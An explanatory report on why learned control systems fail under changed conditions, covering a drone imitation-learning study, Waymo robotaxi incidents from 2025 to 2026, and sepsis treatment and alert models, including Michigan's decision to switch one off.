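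Researchers disagree about the cause of this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and blamed a covariate shift caused by feedback. If the cause is unfamiliar situations, DAgger's labels should fix the problem, but if it is a misleading cue, engineers should remove the cue. The same paper shows that in its own setting, copying the input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of extra data removes the shortcut. It adds that, apart from the expensive option of asking the expert again, each known instance has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another instance.

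### A drone that repeated its last command

Lee (2026) tried both remedies in *Aero-VPA*, a drone study from November 2026. Lee trained a small neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter between waypoints in a forest, using a camera that measures depth as well as color. The demonstrations contained about 5.5 million frames. On 5,000 frames held back from training, the network chose the same type of maneuver as the expert 98.0% of the time, and its speed command was typically off by 0.02 meters per second. It then flew 60 missions and completed none, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

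Lee found the reason by swapping the policy's inputs, which included the camera image, the direction of the goal and the last command sent to the drone. Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from a different frame and measured how much the policy's command changed. For comparison, the expert's commands in two different frames typically differed by 1.13 meters per second.

| Input swapped | Typical change in the command (m/s) |
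|---|---|
| Last command | 0.85 |
| Camera image | 0.01 |
| Goal | 0.01 |

On these frames the policy hardly used the image of the trees. When Lee replaced the last command with the one from another frame, the new output was also close to what the expert had done in that other frame, as it would be if the policy were copying. On the expert's flights, repeating the last command is off by only about 0.02 meters per second, so the shortcut scored almost perfectly, and no test on recorded frames could have exposed it by accuracy alone.

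Lee then hid the last command and retrained the clone. It copied the drone's measured speed instead, which carries nearly the same information, and again failed every mission.

The next experiment used DAgger, in three rounds of 201 missions. The expert labeled every situation the drone reached and took over when a safety check failed. Success in these supervised flights rose from 73.6% to 94.0%, but the expert was still doing more than a third of the flying. Flying alone, the policy from the first round completed 38 of 180 test missions, or 21.1%. After the second round, this fell to 12.8%. Four variants trained on all three rounds, each designed to weaken the shortcut, completed 11.1% to 15.6%. One of them, which hid both the last command and the speed from the policy, no longer copied either but matched the expert much less closely.

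The linear bound for DAgger helps explain this plateau, because it guarantees a good policy only if training achieves a low error in the situations the policy itself encounters. Lee measured that error at about 0.5 meters per second, roughly 25 times the clone's error on the expert's frames, and it hardly changed from round to round. In more than a fifth of these situations, the policy's command pointed over 45 degrees away from the expert's.

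A hand-written safety program helped more than the extra rounds. It kept obstacles seen by the camera in memory for 15 seconds, changed any command that would bring the drone too close to one, and slowed the drone when it moved in a direction outside the camera's view. With the program, the first-round policy completed 52.2% of missions, and its crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, though many of the former crashes became timeouts. All six retrained policies gained 30 to 34 percentage points, regardless of how they were trained. Lee has yet to test whether a simple rule that steers toward the waypoint would do as well as the learned policy. The drone's uncertainty alarm, a kind of failure detector, was inactive in the last second before each of the 27 crashes that Lee traced without the safety program.

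The expert in this study was a planning program, not a person, and it had the exact position of every tree. The drone's camera covered only 73 degrees, so it missed the causes of some of the expert's turns, much as the drone footage in Bareinboim and colleagues' example missed the tail light. This could account for part of the failure, but it does not explain why the clone made so little use of the trees in view. Human pilots might not have given better data in this respect, since Park and Levine think human movements are usually more strongly linked from one moment to the next than those of earlier scripted demonstrators. All the flights were simulated. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between the versions mean little.

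### Large policies trained on broad data

Cloning is still widely used despite these failures. According to Park and Levine, it is the main basis of large-scale robot control in 2026, and large networks trained this way work across many kinds of tasks. Older studies often used 50 to 300 demonstrations per task, while the new systems train on orders of magnitude more robot data. Smaller clones can also do well when the task is narrow. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained a cloned driver that completed set routes in a simulator without infractions, though they still name compounding error as one of cloning's two main limitations.

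Broad data helps most when the environment is new but the policy has made no mistake. *MOON* (2026) tested four policies that follow written instructions, such as to leave the kitchen and turn left, in simulated buildings that were new to them. Each policy builds on a model already trained on images and text. When started midway along routes they had followed without straying, the policies reached the goal 76.0% of the time. The figure slightly overstates their success because it excludes every run in which they got lost, but it is still a good result for unfamiliar buildings.

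Policies that were on their route reached the goal 76.0% of the time, but those that had strayed more than two meters from it did so only 13.7% of the time. The two rates are not a fair comparison, because runs that go wrong are probably harder to begin with. *MOON* therefore restarted the policies from the same positions with their visual history erased, leaving only the instruction and the current image. Success after straying rose to 28.6%, while success on route fell to 48.3%.

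The retained history kept the policies moving straight ahead. Just after stepping off the route, they carried on without turning in 48% of cases, or 11% with the history erased. In the same positions, a program given the shortest path would have carried on in only 2% of cases. Shuffling the old images, or replacing them with images from another building, did about as much harm as keeping them, so the policies seem to have responded mainly to having a long history rather than to its content. This resembles the inertia of the stopped car, in much larger policies.

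The researchers then added a small module that predicts when the policy is lost and then erases the history, plus a recovery policy trained by reinforcement learning. Overall success rose by 5.2 and 6.0 percentage points on two standard tests. Erasing the history equally often but at random moments made the original policy worse. In cases where a policy had strayed and failed, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded 61.6% of the time with the history erased, compared with 30.3% with it kept.

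## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout, at school buses and in floods

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, where it could not control the conditions its cars met. Companies in the United States must report vehicle safety defects to the federal government, so Waymo's filings include the dates of several failures and sometimes their causes.

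### What Waymo has disclosed about its driver

Only part of how Waymo trains its driving software is public. In experiments published in 2018 and 2022, Waymo combined imitation with other training, but its taxis may use quite different methods. Waymo's recall filings mention other parts of the system, including software that predicts what other road users will do, features that keep the car out of the way of buses, and limits on the weather the cars may drive in. Waymo also designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns.

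Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who provide remote assistance by answering questions that Waymo's cars send in particular situations. The agents advise the software, which does the driving.

A Waymo robotaxi is therefore not a pure imitator, and no source shows that copying human drivers caused any of the incidents below. They are included because they show how a partly learned system and the company that operates it respond to new conditions. They resemble the military cases more than the drone in the forest does in one respect, which is that an organization is responsible for the policy and can rewrite rules or withdraw the cars.

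### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on the main streets. At first, the robotaxis treated the dark lights as four-way stops and drove on, according to testimony by Waymo's Chinmay Jain reported in The Voice of San Francisco. But the software sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. By evening the cars had encountered so many dark lights that these requests were overloading the agents.

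Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, says the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo also admits there that slow answers to the requests added to the traffic jams. Some cars were stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's dispatchers called that line 31 times in all, an official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

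Waymo told state regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". But Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not say how many cars had stalled, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that remote agents can answer 200 requests a minute, and that on a normal day the cars send 100. If each car runs into trouble independently of the others, the total usually stays within 20 or so of 100, and a capacity of 200 looks extravagant. Then the power fails, every car starts meeting dark lights, and 300 requests arrive each minute. After $t$ minutes the backlog $Q$, and the wait $W$ for a new request, are

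$$Q = (300-200)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{Q}{200}$$

After ten minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one will wait five minutes for an agent. If new requests then fall back to 100 a minute, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the backlog, so delays continue after the surge ends.

A real queue would behave somewhat differently. A car that is waiting for an answer may send no further requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it may also block other cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. To free them, an agent would have to answer the car at the front first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Smith also suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly once they have too many, which would make delays longer than a shortage of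 agents alone would explain. The stopped cars cause a policy-induced shift across the fleet, because they create situations that other cars then have to deal with.

The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, but Waymo had relied on its cars needing help at different times. A support team sized for isolated unfamiliar situations is too small when every car meets the same one at once, and doubling the team would help only until a larger outage occurred.

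The confirmation requests were also a practice that Waymo had kept after conditions changed. It had introduced them as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the dark traffic lights, but the software sent the requests, and somebody had decided how readily it should send them.

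Waymo had signals to work with, since the outage was public knowledge within minutes and the company could see its own queue growing. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee had already recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, and that he and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for plans that allowed for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves. Within days it announced an update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example above, this would reduce the number of requests rather than increase the number staff can answer. If the cars sent two-thirds as many, 200 a minute would arrive instead of 300, and no backlog would form. But the software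 would have to be right more often without a person confirming its decisions.

The update addressed dark traffic lights, but there is no evidence yet of how it would perform in another blackout of that size. Stalled cars have made bad traffic in San Francisco worse at least twice since, on 4 July 2026 and during the floods that November.

### School buses and the wrong answer

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. They must stay stopped until the signals end, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down.

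Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles when a new software release changed how they predicted the movements of others on the road. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the path. An engineer who tested the older features and the new predictions separately might well have found nothing wrong with either.

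| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First version of the new software; most cars receive it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September – 14 November | Police and school authorities issue 12 citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
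| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo changed its driving policy between July and September, while the buses and the law stayed the same. The usual checks for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because a school bus produces the same input whether the car runs the old software or the new. The useful signals came from outcomes. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case, and its engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, an Atlanta television station also showed a car driving around a school bus in September, and the regulator cited a media report when it opened its investigation.

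The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and reported them to the regulator. Its letter, quoted by The Robot Report, said that in one case the student "was still in the road". Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Those five are limited evidence against the software, because they all happened in November, while Waymo was still sending it out, and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo said the software had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

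No such doubt applies to what happened two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Then:

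1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The defect in the recall doesn't fit this case, because the car in Austin stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer. This also differs from the blackout, when answers came too late. The board's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the agent said no. But a design in which the car asks a person when in doubt assumes that the person can see better than the car, and here the software was taking the right action until it asked.

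Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. A policy cloned only from the drivers on that street that morning would have learned to drive past the bus. The fault would then have come from copying human drivers, whereas the usual complaint is that the machine lacks their judgment. Robotaxis may well be better than human drivers, but this incident makes that a rather low standard for school buses.

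On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said that every car had the correction, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The regulator will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later violations, but has not yet reached a finding.

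"Most" is hard to interpret here because the faulty software was widely in use for only about two months, while the regulator may have counted later cases for almost a year. There could be more cases after the fix even if each car did much better. The regulator has also kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. The post also includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. If so, something probably improved in the spring. Still, if the fix had removed the only cause, there should have been almost no cases after November 2025, yet most of them came later. The Austin case suggests that the problem had more than one cause.

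### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The San Antonio case had the clearest novelty signal of all, since the car's own sensors detected the danger and the software responded, though not strongly enough. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says Waymo's cars meet situations they have "no script to handle". In San Antonio the car did have a script, but one suited to shallow water, where careful drivers slow down. A system that had learned from ordinary wet-weather driving might do the same in a flood, but this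 is a guess, because Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its filing.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and every version of the software back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus defect, which an update had introduced, this weakness had apparently been there for four years. A car can go a long time without meeting deep water on a fast road, so a flaw in how it responds can go unnoticed.

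On the day of the accident, Waymo suspended service in San Antonio and used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. By mid-May its cars were driving in the city again, but without customers, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). These restrictions keep the cars away from floods but don't change how they behave in one. NHTSA, the regulator, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, which lists the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report once it has that remedy.

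A limit of this kind depends on predicting where the water will be. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in several parts of San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Cars still got stuck, including one described in Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). It stopped in front of a spouting manhole at about 10:20 a.m. and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, which the woman who filmed it complained was the shallowest.

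Across town, passenger Edward Frazer had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support line. He guessed that too many people were calling. If he was right, the support line had the same weakness as the confirmation requests in December, though the staff who talk to passengers may not be the ones who advise cars. Waymo paused the service around 11 a.m.

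The cars on Oak Street made nearly the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. Stopping at deep water is far safer for the car than driving in, but a car stopped in the last open lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. It is unclear whether Waymo had made its cars more cautious about water after April. Some human drivers also got into trouble, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck elsewhere in the city.

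Five days later, with more rain and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo agreed to stop its San Francisco service before the storm, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no end date, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. A forecast is a good novelty signal because it arrives early and applies to every car at once. But closing a taxi service for heavy rain leaves the difficult conditions to human drivers.

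### Closed lanes on the freeway

The clearest example of a recurring problem is Waymo's cars driving into construction zones. In April 2026, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working.

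NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second reason resembles the school-bus defect, in which a car moved when it should have stayed put because it was trying to keep out of a bus's way, which is usually a good goal. In both cases the fault lay in how the software ranked its goals, which is different from copying a bad example.

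Waymo stopped freeway trips again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had installed new software in all of them by 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when uncertain. But Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that after the update three cars still entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

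California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, where the order did not apply, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

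### The crash record

Waymo's data show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation. Waymo has an obvious interest in what the data show, but the incidents above do not contradict them. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus defect, and the car in San Antonio was empty.

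Other cases are more serious. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and federal investigators opened inquiries. A cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo cars blocking a bike lane. Maxwell also mentions a passenger who climbed out of a window after a car drove into floodwater. These cases are too few to show how the cars compare with human drivers, who injure many pedestrians and cyclists every day. The right measure is injuries per mile, and Waymo seems to do well on it.

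But the overall crash rate is a poor measure of safety on unusual days. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. If 1,000 of them each drove 20 miles during the blackout, those 20,000 miles would be 0.02% of the total. Even if they were ten times as dangerous as normal driving, they would have raised the overall crash rate by less than 0.2%, which is too little to notice.

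Crash counts also leave out some of the harm. Officials in Austin said that Waymo cars obstructed the emergency response to a mass shooting in March 2026, and a collision rate does not include blocked ambulances. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely true, but the incidents come in clusters rather than being spread evenly over the rides. Seven Waymo cars misjudged a row of cones on the same day, while human drivers who make that mistake mostly do so one at a time, for their own reasons.

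## Sepsis software trained on hospital records

A mistake in intensive care is harder to see than a robotaxi driving into a flood, because patients can die after good treatment or recover after bad treatment. Software that learns from hospital records therefore needs a way to work out which recorded decisions helped.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage that occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control. It plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Doctors give antibiotics against the infection and intravenous fluids to support the circulation. If fluids can't keep the blood pressure up, the patient is in septic shock and also needs vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence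 in health care* puts hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40% and notes that doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

### What the records mix together

A hospital record describes the patient, but it also shows what clinicians thought. A blood culture is in the record because somebody suspected an infection, and a large dose of vasopressor is there because somebody judged the blood pressure dangerously low. Suppose doctors give a drug to 100 very ill patients, of whom 40 die, and withhold it from 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 5 die. The drug looks deadly, although without it 60 of the very ill patients might have died instead of 40. Software can correct for this only if the record contains the information the doctors used to tell the two groups apart.

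Even the diagnosis depends partly on what people did. Researchers often identify past sepsis cases by looking for orders of cultures and antibiotics, which leaves out patients whom nobody treated. Differences in what hospitals are paid for treating sepsis also led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

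### The AI Clinician

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published a treatment policy learned from past doctors' choices. They called it the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It has three main parts:

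- **States.** The team cut each record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients.
- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible treatments per block.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned the policy 100 points, and one who had died cost it 100.

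The team counted how often each treatment had led from each state to each other state, and used the counts as probabilities. The value of a state $s$ under the best policy is then

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that treatment $a$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward on arriving there, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state the policy recommends the treatment that achieves the maximum.

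The program used reinforcement learning but ran no trials of its own, learning only from what doctors had already done. Unlike a behavioral clone, it can recommend a treatment that only a minority of doctors chose if the patients who received it did better. But it can't recommend anything doctors never tried, and the team also removed rare options as a safety measure.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, with patients receiving vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The policy's estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, but this is weak evidence, because the recommendations may match doctors' choices most often for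 patients who are easy to treat.

### Scoring a policy that has treated nobody

The figure of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from records of people following a different one. The method takes a weighted average of past results, and gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Each patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

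The numerator is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received in block $t$, and the denominator is how often doctors chose that treatment in that state. For the test, the team had the policy choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24. If doctors chose the recommended treatment and one of the others equally often, a patient who received the other treatment in a single block counts about 1/2,400 as much as a patient who received the recommended treatment in every block.

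The result may therefore depend on only a few patients. A typical record has about 14 blocks. If doctors and the policy agreed at random half the time, they would agree in every block for only one patient in 16,000, or about five of the 79,073. Agreement in real records is surely less random, so more patients would match, but they may not be typical.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues showed that the same kind of evaluation usually ranked a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for a no-drug policy is based only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that this effect can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do.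 The reply reasonably defends their policy but not the evaluation method, which can evidently give a terrible policy a very high score. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem and avoids such scores.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also concede the critics' main point, writing that "when the two policies differ, little inference can be drawn". This is a serious limitation because advice is useful only when it differs from what a doctor would have done anyway. They present it as a sign of safety that more than 5% of the doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, but in the other 237, at most 5% had. They also described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

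Rare treatments are especially dangerous for the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes a 2019 argument that the usual treatments for these patients have reliably poor results, while unusual ones may look good by luck. Suppose 40% of a group survive whatever doctors do, and that doctors have tried each of 20 unusual treatments on only six patients. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the 20 treatments will have five or more survivors. A program that picks the treatment with the highest average survival would then recommend it. The AI Clinician's limits on rare options reduce this risk but don't remove it.

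Doctors may also have acted on facts missing from the record, like the tail light in Bareinboim and colleagues' example. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test of this in which Oberst and Sontag used a simulator of sepsis patients and hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes from the learning program. Off-policy evaluation overestimated the resulting policy, which performed poorly when they ran it on simulated patients. Nobody can safely check a policy this way on real patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that doctors who know more than the record shows may get better results than the software even when the evaluation ranks them lower.

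### Successors and a test with doctors

Later systems have had the same difficulty. The AI Clinician II, described in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), scored higher than both its predecessor and the doctors, but the scores again came from off-policy evaluation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a newer method trained on the same Boston database. Its measures include how often the policy agrees with clinicians. High agreement is reassuring about safety, but the measure favors policies that copy them.

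A successor model from Sivaraman and colleagues compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatment plans has the lowest estimated risk of death. On 6,928 patients, it scored better than the doctors overall. But for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, its advantage disappeared and it may have been worse than the doctors. Severe illness alone didn't have this effect. The model did worst on patients with complicated conditions, the ones doctors most want advice about.

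The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complicated written cases each, and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Without advice, physicians chose a treatment the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%. The gain could be due to chance, but such poor advice strikingly did not make decisions worse.

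When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighboring dose. One wrote that feeling "someone else was watching over me" led to more thought about the patient. But physicians also became more likely to adopt the exact recommendation, from 8.0% to 26.8% of decisions, and they adopted bad recommendations about as readily as good ones. A list of treatments to avoid, meant to leave physicians more freedom, led to optimal choices only 42.9% of the time.

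### The Epic Sepsis Model

The AI Clinician was a research project, but hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis but does not recommend treatment. It computes a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital set the alert to go off at a score of 6.

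The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the doctor then gets an alert for a condition they already suspected. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the alert counts as a successful early warning. The drone in Lee's study used a similar shortcut when it repeated its last command.

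Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools outside studies covering 922,754 cases and reports 0.65. Results differed widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83.

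The low end of that range, 0.47, comes from a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, who counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognized sepsis and started treatment. The model did slightly worse than chance in that period, which is the only time a warning would have given clinicians new information.

University of Michigan researchers had tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already flagged, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, a figure quoted in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. These stays were all before the pandemic, so the model was already weak under ordinary conditions.

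Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems.

| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
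| Version 2, before clinicians recognized sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |

The new version keeps most of its accuracy before clinicians act, so the old version did not have to depend on their suspicions. The new version's correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the hospital system. But staff would still have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

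### Spring 2020 at Michigan

COVID-19 reached American hospitals in large numbers in March 2020. Hospitals canceled planned operations to make room, and patients with the new virus filled many of the beds. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how the number of alerts from the Epic model changed in four health systems, including Michigan's, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

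| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the third week, nurses who were already caring for the first wave of COVID-19 patients received more than twice as many alerts a day as they would have if the share of patients with an alert had stayed at its old level. At that level, the smaller number of patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day.

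Part of the rise came from a covariate shift. People who come in for planned surgery are fairly healthy, and once they stayed home, the remaining patients were sicker on average. But Finlayson and colleagues write that the pandemic also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. The model's inputs for a feverish patient who was getting worse were much the same as before, but the patient was now far more likely to have a virus.

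It is less clear whether the extra alerts were false, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found such sepsis in 28.2% of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis. Antibiotics, which treat bacterial sepsis, do not work against a virus.

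At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem first. They told the hospital that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable, judging by their workload rather than by measuring the model's accuracy. A committee led by the physician Karandeep Singh oversaw the hospital's clinical AI and had the authority to turn models off. The committee turned off the sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

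Singh co-authored both the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues and the count of alerts, so the published account comes partly from the person who led the decision. The letter calls the alerts "spurious", but the count cannot show that they were. The decision was still sensible, because the committee could not have waited for a proper study of accuracy in the middle of the first wave, and Michigan's own data from 2018 and 2019 suggest that patients lost little when the alerts stopped. Alert volume was a crude signal, but nurses could see it without knowing which patients had sepsis.

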